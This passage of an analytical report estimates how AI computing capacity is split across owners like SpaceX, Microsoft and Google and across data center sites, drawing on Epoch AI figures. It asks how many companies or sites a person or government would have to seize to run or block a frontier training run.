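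Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later deals between the two companies raised the maximum total to $120.5 billion, though IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that this sum can fall under certain conditions.

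SpaceX may have another way to take the chips back. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) describes an alleged clause that would let SpaceXAI reclaim the capacity if Claude harmed humanity. The report is unconfirmed, and it doesn't explain who would decide what counts as harm. Such a clause would mainly save SpaceX time, since it can already end the agreement after 90 days without citing harm.

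Someone who took over SpaceX could therefore legally get Colossus 1 back from Anthropic in about three months, or sooner by breaking the contract. They would also control Colossus 2, for a total of about 1.4 million H100e. But Google has agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from October 2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 and Google's share leaves at most about 830,000 H100e that a seizer could use without ending a lease. The true number is lower because Anthropic and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, also rent some of the remaining capacity.

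A seizer who took all of SpaceX's chips for their own use would lose the tenants' rent and have to cover SpaceX's expenses some other way. At the rates in the early agreements, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI would together pay SpaceX about $2.3 billion a month. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX gets more than half its revenue from renting compute to its two largest tenants.

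The chips at the two sites may also be hard to use together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Colossus 1 has mostly older Hopper chips, while Colossus 2 has Blackwells. Even with its own engineers, SpaceX apparently found it more useful to rent out the older site than to combine the two for its own training. A seizer might have the same problem, in which case the total H100e at both sites would overstate what they could do on a single training run.

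Taking over Anthropic would instead give the seizer Claude's weights, the company's researchers and its rights under contracts with many suppliers. Anthropic already used about 1.19 million H100e before it rented Colossus 1. Even if it had added nothing else since, the seizer would on paper gain more than five times as much compute as from Colossus 1 alone.

Taking control of Anthropic would require the cooperation of very few people. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide an ordinary vote. But the founders can't vote to keep Colossus 1 if SpaceX wants it back. Amazon and Google could also refuse to serve a company under new control, whatever their contracts required, and Anthropic owned very few chips in 2025.

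The difference between owner and tenant is even larger in a seizure for denial. A seizer who controlled SpaceX could shut down Colossus 1 for everyone, but Anthropic would still have most of its compute elsewhere. Shutting down Anthropic would stop one laboratory but leave the chips with SpaceX, Amazon and Google, which could use them or rent them to another developer.

### OpenAI: one tenant and several owners

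OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e came mainly from chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It also signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Neither OpenAI nor its suppliers publish the full split.

CoreWeave's accounts allow a rough estimate of its share of OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI provided about 20 percent of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or around $400 million. That is roughly 3 percent of the $12.5 billion OpenAI would spend in an average quarter under its $50 billion plan for the year. CoreWeave's actual share that quarter was probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI was still adding compute and so was likely spending less than the year's average.

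Even this figure may miss some of CoreWeave's chips that OpenAI uses. Microsoft provided another 45 percent of CoreWeave's revenue and may have passed some of the capacity it rented on to OpenAI. If CoreWeave cut off Microsoft, OpenAI could then lose compute that its own contract with CoreWeave doesn't cover.

Taking over CoreWeave would therefore give a seizer all of CoreWeave's chips but probably only a small part of OpenAI's compute. Taking over Microsoft would capture far more compute, since Microsoft owned about twice as much as OpenAI used from all its suppliers, though much of it runs other customers' work. If OpenAI lost Microsoft, it could keep operating with chips from Oracle and its other suppliers, though probably on a smaller scale.

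Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. This may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own capacity, or about 440,000 H100e, which Epoch AI probably doesn't count in its figure of 1.74 million for OpenAI. OpenAI may not be able to move this capacity to research. Someone who took over Microsoft would get these chips with OpenAI's models already running on them, and taking over OpenAI would not necessarily be enough to shut them off.

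Whoever seized OpenAI would get its weights, its researchers, and contracts for more compute than all but four companies owned. To keep that compute, they would need the suppliers' consent and the money to pay for it. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and whoever took over would have to keep paying while investors, customers and employees decided whether to stay. If the suppliers refused, the lab might have too few chips to train its next model.

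OpenAI doesn't appear in the previous section's minimum counts because it owned so few chips. Cutting off its compute by seizing the companies that owned the chips it used would have required at least three captures in 2025 and probably five by late 2026. Seizing OpenAI itself would require only one, but would leave its suppliers free to serve its competitors. Google, by contrast, owns its chips, runs its own data centers and has its own laboratory, so whoever seized it would get a frontier developer and the compute to run it without needing another cloud company's consent.

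### Would captured data centers keep working?

Seizure for use, unlike seizure for denial, would require electricity, cooling, replacement parts and skilled people for as long as the work lasted.

A frontier data center needs an uninterrupted supply of electricity on the scale of a city's. Colossus 1's chips and their supporting equipment can draw 340 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the site gets its power through several substations. An operator can't quickly replace a supply that large, and power companies can also have the right to interrupt it. A 2025 Texas law, for instance, requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to be ready to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing.

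Some sites generate their own electricity, but they still depend on outsiders for fuel and permits. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI installed gas turbines for its Tennessee data center just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Someone who controlled the building would still need the power plant and a gas supplier willing to deliver to it. The site's batteries can help with short interruptions but can't replace the turbines for long.

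Cooling is just as urgent, because without it, chips working at full speed overheat within minutes and then slow down or shut off. Even planned changes to cooling can take machines out of use. Epoch AI estimates that usable compute at Colossus 1 fell from about 276,000 to 209,000 H100e when SpaceXAI replaced cooling equipment there in 2025, and that it recovered by early November. Epoch AI based this estimate partly on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

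Hardware also fails often when thousands of chips work together. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that 419 unexpected failures interrupted 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Meta lost little time to these failures. During training, the computers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so that a failure destroys only the work done since the last one. Meta's software could usually find the problem and restart the run automatically, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. The chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

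Larger runs face more interruptions because any of their chips can fail. If chips fail at the same rate as Meta's did, the average time between interruptions for a run on *N* chips is:

3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ *N*

By a rough estimate, a failure would interrupt a training run on 100,000 chips about every half hour, though newer chips may fail more or less often. A seizer without good recovery software could lose much of the training time to restarts. Inference is easier to keep running because an operator can run many separate copies of a model on small groups of chips, so one failure stops only one copy.

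Without spare parts, a captured data center would also lose capacity over time. In 54 days, Meta counted 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory, equal to 1.3 percent of its chips, a rate of about 9 percent a year. If every such fault ruined one chip and nobody replaced it, 91 percent of the chips would still work after a year. But Meta's servers each held eight chips, and if one bad chip disabled the whole server, only about 48 percent of the servers would still work. Both estimates are pessimistic, since some chips work again after a restart and technicians can combine good parts from broken servers. Even by these estimates, a seizer with few spares could run a site for months while its capacity slowly declined.

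New parts would mostly have to come from the manufacturers. Most of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan, as Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Whoever seized the data centers could probably rely on existing stocks for some time if they needed only spares, but they would depend much more on new chips to build the next generation of models.

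A data center needs few people on site for the amount of money invested in it. When Meta announced its Louisiana data center in 2024, state officials expected it to create about 500 permanent jobs on site. Technicians replace parts and maintain the cooling and electrical systems, but many of the engineers who manage the software work elsewhere, so capturing the building would not secure their help. Some of their knowledge is also specific to one type of hardware. Many companies delayed their first Blackwell racks for months in early 2025, reportedly because of overheating, even though they had the machines and their suppliers wanted to help.

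Access credentials would be a further obstacle. Operators use passwords, cryptographic keys and other checks to control who can give the machines instructions, and the people or systems that hold these credentials may be far from the site. Someone who seized the building without the credentials might be unable to run the existing software or read the stored data. They might be able to set up some of the machines from scratch, but this would take time and skilled engineers, and it would not recover the models or scheduling software that had run there.

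The change of user at Colossus 1 shows how quickly a transfer can go when everyone cooperates. Anthropic expected access to the whole site within a month of signing. It had engineers who had worked with several kinds of chips, and SpaceX wanted the rent, so it had good reason to help. Someone who took control through a company's board or a legal order might keep much of that cooperation, at least as long as the employees accepted the new management. Someone who took the buildings by force would probably have to replace many of the people and systems before the chips could do frontier work again.

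## How many data centers hold the capacity?

Seizing buildings rather than companies would take many more captures. The most detailed public list of sites is Epoch AI's data center explorer. A copy from November 30, 2026 covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest together have about 4.85 million H100e and 28 percent of that power.

| Site | State | Thousand H100e | IT power (megawatts) | Share of tracked power |
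|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,475 | 1,246 | 7.9% |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 1,019 | 824 | 5.2% |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 818 | 1,037 | 6.6% |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | 770 | 676 | 4.3% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 769 | 636 | 4.1% |
| All five | | 4,851 | 4,419 | 28% |

These figures replace Epoch AI's November 6 chart, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 megawatts, which increases the estimated total for SpaceX's two Memphis sites from 1.4 million to about 1.75 million H100e.

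The 99 sites have a capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. They typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, since some machines are always idle or under repair.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, the news, commercial databases and social media. They find others by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby. In Mississippi they knew only which county to search, so they scanned satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognized Amazon's buildings because they looked like ones in Indiana.

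Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories in images by looking for a combination of rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the hardest to hide, because the chips give off so much heat that the equipment usually has to stand outside or on the roof. Permits provide some of the details missing from the images. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so operators need air quality permits, which list the number and size of the generators. Those figures used to indicate a site's peak power fairly well, but the largest new sites increasingly have less backup than they would need to run at full load.

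If the number of chips is unknown, Epoch AI estimates the power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type and size, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

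A known chip count makes for a better estimate:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For most sites, Epoch AI doesn't know the number of chips, so it estimates the number from the site's power. It assumes the owner installed the chip models it had bought about three months earlier, then converts the chips into H100e.

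Abilene shows how an estimate develops as a site grows. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), the site has eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts of IT power and about 127,000 H100e. The first was fully running by late September 2025, the second by Christmas, and two more around May 2026. In September an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, which equals Epoch AI's figure of 103 megawatts per building.

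Nobody has confirmed that the last two buildings at Abilene are operating. Epoch AI assumed that building 8, which had reached a certain stage of construction in March, would take about seven months from that stage to start operating, as building 3 did. A quarter of Abilene's million H100e is therefore inferred from the pace of earlier work. Without it, the site would have 764,000 H100e and drop from second place to fifth.

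### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects a site's true IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 600 megawatts probably has between 430 and 840. For compute, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.3 for the sites that have held the record for size, which it has studied most closely, and 1.5 for the rest. The difference of 1,000 H100e between Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta is within this margin of error, so it doesn't show which is larger, and either could be larger than New Carlisle.

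Some errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, which would have implied 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Misidentifying a chip can matter as much. Epoch AI's data in June 2026 credited an Alibaba site in China with about 130,000 H100e. Globaia's (2026) September copy of the data lists the site's chips as H20s, a slower Nvidia model, and puts its compute at only 32,000 H100e.

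Google's data center at Pryor, Oklahoma, has the most erratic record. The June data listed it at about 310,000 H100e. On July 29, Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) listed it at 26,000 H100e and 53 megawatts. On September 3, Epoch AI listed it at 637,000 H100e and 368 megawatts. The site was expanding that summer, but expansion can't explain the drop in July.

The last Pryor figure also implies about 1,730 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* (2026) lists 324,000 H100e and 333 megawatts for another Google site, or about 970 H100e per megawatt. If Pryor's chips were no more efficient than New Albany's, its compute would be about 360,000 H100e.

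Errors like these affect a total less than a ranking, since an overestimate at one site can offset an underestimate at another. But they wouldn't cancel if the method were biased, for instance if it assumed too little cooling overhead at every site.

### How much of the world's compute is on the list

The first 13 sites Epoch AI published, in November 2025, had about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By the end of March 2026, tracked sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation, or 26 percent of the roughly 20.2 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44 percent across 86 sites in September. Most of the increase since March probably reflects added sites and revised estimates, not that the world's chips moved into larger buildings.

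The latest estimate, from November 6, is 45 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78. The range is wide because the figures for the world's operating compute and the compute at the tracked sites are both rough estimates.

Epoch AI has deliberately left out much of the remaining 55 percent. It includes American sites only if they will have roughly 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, and with some exceptions it skips data centers that opened before 2024. An older campus whose owner has filled it with new AI chips may therefore be missing from the data, even though anyone can see it on a map.

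Other sites are hard to find or recognize. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips without cooling fans visible from above. A company can also rent part of a shared building, as SpaceXAI does in Atlanta for a cluster of about 11,500 H100e. An observer can then learn little about any one tenant from the building's cooling.

Epoch AI's coverage figure doesn't separate sites that leave no public trace from sites its researchers have excluded or not yet studied. On the central estimate, sites without a public trace could therefore hold anywhere from almost none to 55 percent of the world's compute. These sites are probably small, because a site with hundreds of megawatts needs cooling, a substation and permits, and tends to attract reporters.

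### The minimum count of sites

Five sites hold a quarter of the tracked power. The largest four have 24.1 percent, so the fifth is needed, but only just.

The explorer's summary totals only power, so counting by compute requires estimating the total. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, all 99 sites would hold about 17.2 million H100e. Globaia's file, which turns Epoch AI's records into a monthly series, has about 1,050 H100e per megawatt in September, which would give 16.5 million. This is only a rough check, because Globaia fills in the months between observations with values that *The Build-out* describes as inference. If the total is 17 million, a quarter is 4.25 million, which again takes five sites.

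Capturing half of the tracked compute, 8.5 million H100 equivalents, would take about 15 data centers. The figures for sites below the top five come from Epoch AI's site records and its June data, which included forecasts for the following months. The June data also contains a test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site and has to be left out of any total.

| Rank | Site | Thousand H100e | Running total | Basis |
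|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Five largest | 4,851 | 4,851 | Explorer, November |
| 6 | Google Pryor, Oklahoma | 637 | 5,488 | Site record, September |
| 7 | Amazon Madison, Mississippi | 510 | 5,998 | Forecast for September |
| 8 | DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 490 | 6,488 | Forecast for October |
| 9 | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 450 | 6,938 | Estimate for April |
| 10 | Google New Albany, Ohio | 324 | 7,262 | Site record, September |
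| 11 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | 276 | 7,538 | Site record, June |
| 12 | Fluidstack Lake Mariner, New York | 270 | 7,808 | Forecast for October |
| 13 | CoreWeave Denton, Texas | 250 | 8,058 | Forecast for June |
| 14 | Google Goodnight, Texas | 250 | 8,308 | Forecast for August |
| 15 | Google Columbus, Ohio | 220 | 8,528 | Estimate for May |

Without any of the forecast growth, the count would be 20. It could also be lower than 15, because Epoch AI has added more than 40 sites since June and some may belong in the table. Reaching half of 15.7 gigawatts would still take at least 11 data centers, because no site outside the top five has more than 636 megawatts.

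The number of data centers worldwide depends on how large the untracked sites are. If the 17 million H100e at tracked sites are 45 percent of the total, the world has about 38 million in operation, and 21 million of them are at untracked sites.

If the untracked sites have the same mix of sizes as the tracked ones, every count rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2. Suppose instead that all the untracked compute is at small sites with 50,000 H100e each, about the size of a CoreWeave data center in Norway. A seizer who first took all 99 tracked sites would still be about 1.9 million H100e short of half the world's compute, and would need nearly 40 small sites as well.

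| Share of world compute | Untracked sites resemble tracked ones | Untracked sites are all small |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 11 | about 20 |
| 50% | about 33 | about 140 |

The true number is probably between the two columns. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and doubts that it has missed many of record size, so the untracked sites should be smaller on average than the tracked ones. But some are surely larger than 50,000 H100e, especially at older campuses and outside the United States. Even if every untracked site were as large as Fairwater Atlanta, seizing half of the world's compute would require capturing 24 sites.

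The range widens further because it is uncertain how much of the world's compute Epoch AI's list covers. If it covers 78 percent, capturing half of the world's compute would take about 19 sites on the first assumption and about 30 on the second. If it covers 30 percent, the counts are about 50 and 325. Smaller untracked sites would raise the second count further. Three companies owned half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so on any of these assumptions a seizer would have to capture several times as many data centers as companies.

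### What counts as one site

Epoch AI groups buildings into sites using a 10-kilometer rule of thumb, but other sources group them differently. Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, although they are in the same city and have the same owner. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, treats them as part of one four-property campus that straddles the Tennessee–Mississippi border. *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter article on the largest campuses, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis combines Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, into one cluster and its sites around Omaha, including those in Council Bluffs, Iowa, into another.

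Merging the sites in this way lowers the count a little. The two Colossus sites would have 1.75 million H100e together, Google's Columbus and New Albany sites 544,000, and its Omaha and Council Bluffs sites about 300,000. Four sites instead of five would then hold a quarter of the tracked compute, and 13 instead of 15 would hold half.

Grouping data centers by location, regardless of owner, changes the ranking more. Google's New Albany campus is across the street from Meta's. Together with Google's Columbus site, they have about 1.3 million H100e, which would put central Ohio second after Memphis, even without counting the Amazon and Microsoft data centers that Epoch AI found there. This grouping would suit someone whose authority covers a territory, such as a state official, while a company's managers would care more about which buildings are theirs.

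The count is much higher for individual buildings. Half of the tracked compute would fill about 67 buildings the size of one at Abilene. A single site can also mix several kinds of facilities. Epoch AI's notes, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, describe Meta's Prometheus site as a combination of weatherproof tents, Meta's usual data center buildings and space rented in other companies' facilities. Seizing Meta's own buildings there would not necessarily capture the rented space.

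### Where the sites are

Five states have 37 of the 99 tracked sites, with 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Many of the newer sites are near major power lines and fiber networks in the Midwest and South. Epoch AI's search has favored the United States, and the sites it tracks abroad are mostly smaller, although Nusajaya in Malaysia is among the 15 largest in the table above.

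The number of sites in a state is a poor guide to its compute. None of the 15 largest sites is in Virginia, Nebraska or Iowa, and the two Colossus sites in Tennessee together have more H100e than the three Texas sites on the list combined.

| State | Sites among the 15 largest | Millions of H100e at those sites |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 2 | 1.75 |
| Texas | 3 | 1.52 |
| Ohio | 3 | 1.31 |

These three states have about 4.6 million H100e at eight sites, more than a quarter of the tracked total. But the five largest sites are in five different states, and the 15 sites that make up half the total are spread over nine states and Malaysia. A governor could reach at most the sites in one state, which probably hold well under a fifth of the tracked compute in any state.

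Clustering also exposes several sites to the same local conditions. For example, the Texas law that can require large new electricity users to cut consumption in a grid emergency could affect more than one of the sites there at once.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

Colossus 1 became the largest single site in September 2024, with 100,000 H100e. New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025 and Fairwater Atlanta 370,000 that October. New Carlisle and Prometheus then alternated as the largest site until Colossus 2 passed both in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI fitted a trend to these records and found that the largest site's compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 H100e by late November, after the study appeared, which fits this trend almost exactly.

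The growth rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten data points, each an estimate. Epoch AI repeated the analysis 1,000 times with random errors added to the sizes and dates. The middle 90 percent of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year.

The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Together, the two rates imply that compute per megawatt at the record sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year, mainly because newer chips are more efficient.

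Data centers are getting larger, but the world's total compute is growing too, so it isn't necessarily concentrating in fewer sites. New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, had about 470,000 H100e, or 3 to 4 percent of the 12 to 16 million then in operation. Colossus 2, now the largest, has about 4 percent of the current 38 million. Given the uncertainty in both totals, the largest site's share has hardly changed.

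It may even fall for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected two new sites to catch up with the trend: QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with about 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Each would have more than twice Colossus 2's current compute.

By power, the five largest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are the following.

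| Site | Planned IT power (megawatts) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |

Forecasts like these have often been too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, and it now expects the second quarter of 2028. It expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt of total power in July 2026, but the site probably did so about four months later. In June it forecast nearly a million H100e at Cedar Rapids by mid-November, enough to rank third, but the site was not among the top five at the end of November.

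Companies can also drop a project after construction has begun. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, which covers the Stargate program's seven American sites, notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Epoch AI's June data listed Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has another site, has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Michigan.

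If all five sites in the table are finished on time, they will have about 9.1 gigawatts. Globaia's series, which includes Epoch AI's forecasts for sites already under construction by September 2026, puts the total for mid-2028 at about 34 gigawatts. The top five would then have 27 percent of the tracked power, almost the same share as today, and capturing a quarter of it would still require seizing five sites. Their share will be smaller if companies start and finish other large sites before then.

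## How much would have to be captured?

One large data center has enough chips to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI has documented. Preventing everyone else from training such a model would mean capturing nearly all the world's AI chips and then controlling the supply of new ones. Both amounts depend on how much compute training a frontier model takes, which changes from year to year.

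### Compute for one training run

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. The number of chips for a run of that size depends on how fast each chip works in practice and how long the run lasts:

number of H100s = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per H100 × seconds of training)

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and some calculations need slower number formats. A reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about a fifth of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. For a run of 90 days, the result is:

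5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 161,000

That is 0.8 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

A second method gives a lower number. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for one hour) and cost $490 million. Doing that much computing in 90 days would take about 114,000 chips. Each chip would then have done about 5.6 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, so the whole difference between the two methods comes from the assumed efficiency. Epoch AI warns that its estimate relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

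A developer with fewer chips can do the same training by running them for longer. Many training runs now exceed 100 days, according to Epoch AI, which considered runs of two to nine months in an older study of whether AI could keep scaling through 2030. A run using as much compute as Grok 4's would take 241,000 H100s over two months, or 54,000 over nine.

### Seizure for use

According to Epoch AI's estimates and forecasts, each of the 15 largest sites in the previous section has at least 220,000 H100e, enough to complete the run in 90 days. Any of the seven largest owners also has enough, since even xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A seizer who wanted to use the computing would therefore need to capture only one site or one owner, and would have many other targets to try if the first attempt failed.

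No single site was large enough until recently. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, the first to pass 161,000 H100e was Colossus 1, which reached 200,000 in February 2025. By that December, Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs every month. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so 20 such runs use almost as much compute as Grok 4's training did.

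A whole laboratory would need more chips than a single final training run. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000, likely more. He said that occupying around half the company's chips for three months would "be pretty irresponsible". The article also cites an estimate that inference took 44 percent of OpenAI's compute.

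Someone who wanted to run a whole laboratory would therefore do better to compare a captured site with a laboratory's total computing use. In December 2025 the five leading laboratories each used between 0.62 and 1.74 million H100e. Colossus 2 (about 1.5 million H100e) and Abilene (about 1 million) are both now within that range, so one site could still be enough to run a laboratory as large as a leading one was a year ago.

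Matching today's largest laboratory would take more. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would give OpenAI roughly 7 million H100e by the end of the year. That is close to the combined total of the ten largest sites, about 7.3 million. Capturing Google alone could still be enough. If it has kept its quarter of the world's compute, it now has more than 9 million H100e in operation, though it uses much of that for its own products and cloud customers.

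Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would come about 17 months after Grok 4, around the end of 2026, and would need 1.6 million H100 equivalents for 90 days.

Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100e, is slightly too small to finish the larger run in 90 days but could do it in about 98. In August Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027, which would shorten the run to 79 days. Four companies had enough chips for the larger run at the end of 2025: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Capturing one company or data center can therefore still be enough for one larger run, but the seizer would have far fewer targets to choose from and might have no chips left for experiments or customers.

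### Seizure for denial

Capturing all five hyperscalers, which owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, would leave other owners with 29 percent of 20 million H100e, or about 5.8 million. On paper, that is enough for 36 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

| Size of run | H100e for 90 days | Share of the 2025 world total | Simultaneous runs possible on 5.8 million H100e |
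|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 161,000 | 0.8% | 36 |
| Ten times larger | 1.6 million | 8% | 3.6 |
| A hundred times larger | 16 million | 80% | 0.4 |

The real number of runs would be much lower than 36. If installation takes three months, about a fifth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Many of the rest are at small sites belonging to dozens of owners. In its study of scaling through 2030, Epoch AI assumed that a company building a distributed training network could gather only about 10 to 40 percent of the existing supply. The owners would also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

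A rough stress test combines these deductions. With 16 million H100e running worldwide, the remaining owners would have 4.64 million. They might pool 40 percent of that, or only 10 percent. If they served customers on the same scale as OpenAI, 44 percent of the pooled compute would go to inference. A further assumption, which has no direct evidence behind it, is that a third of what is left goes to the final run and the rest to experiments.

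| | 40 percent pooled | 10 percent pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | 1.86 million H100e | 0.46 million H100e |
| Grok 4's run, using all of it | 8 days | 31 days |
| Grok 4's run, after inference and experiments | 42 days | 167 days |
| A run ten times larger, using all of it | 78 days | 312 days |
| A run ten times larger, after inference and experiments | 14 months | 4.6 years |

Even in the worst case, capturing the five hyperscalers would leave the remaining owners able to train another Grok 4 in less than six months. It might prevent them from completing a run ten times larger, but only if they kept serving customers and running experiments as usual. In an emergency, they could set most of that work aside and finish the larger run in two and a half to ten months.

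The remainder also includes just over 1 million H100e in China. A seizer who cared only about American rivals could leave those chips out, reducing the remainder to about 4.8 million H100e and the number of simultaneous runs from 36 to 30. China's share makes it harder to deny frontier models to everyone, because it is enough for six Grok 4 runs and an American government or executive would have little authority over it.

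To leave others with less than 161,000 H100e, a seizer would have to capture 99.2 percent of the world total. The seven largest owners had 78 percent. If every other owner were the size of Tesla, which had 120,000 H100e, the seizer would also need 36 of them, for a total of 43 companies. Many of the remaining owners are probably smaller, so the count is likely higher.

The count would fall if the owners couldn't pool their chips, though small owners can partly make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Tesla could complete Grok 4's training run in about four months, but not in 90 days. Only the four largest owners could complete the run ten times larger within 90 days. Within nine months, Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI could each complete it too, so the seizer would have to capture seven owners instead of four.

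A training run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute would be easier to prevent by seizing chips than to carry out with seized chips. It would take 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Capturing Google's chips alone would leave too few for the run, while carrying it out would require the chips of at least eight owners. But the world's stock of chips is growing too. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and the stock threefold, a frontier run's share of the stock would rise by only about two-thirds a year, taking roughly eight years to go from 0.8 percent to half. Neither trend is likely to last that long.

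### Training across several sites

Whether chips scattered across several sites are useful for training depends largely on how much data the sites have to exchange. In data parallelism, the simplest method, each site has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. The sites then combine their proposed changes to the weights and update their copies before starting the next step, so every site has to wait for the slowest one.

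Google has trained this way for several years. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that the company had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across multiple sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

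In the same article, Epoch AI examined whether the method could support a run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. It imagined 23 data centers next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, with more than 10 gigawatts of power in total and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber connecting them. Running at 30 percent of peak speed, their chips could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

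The model in this example learns from 2,000 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and updates its weights after every 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million updates, so each one can take:

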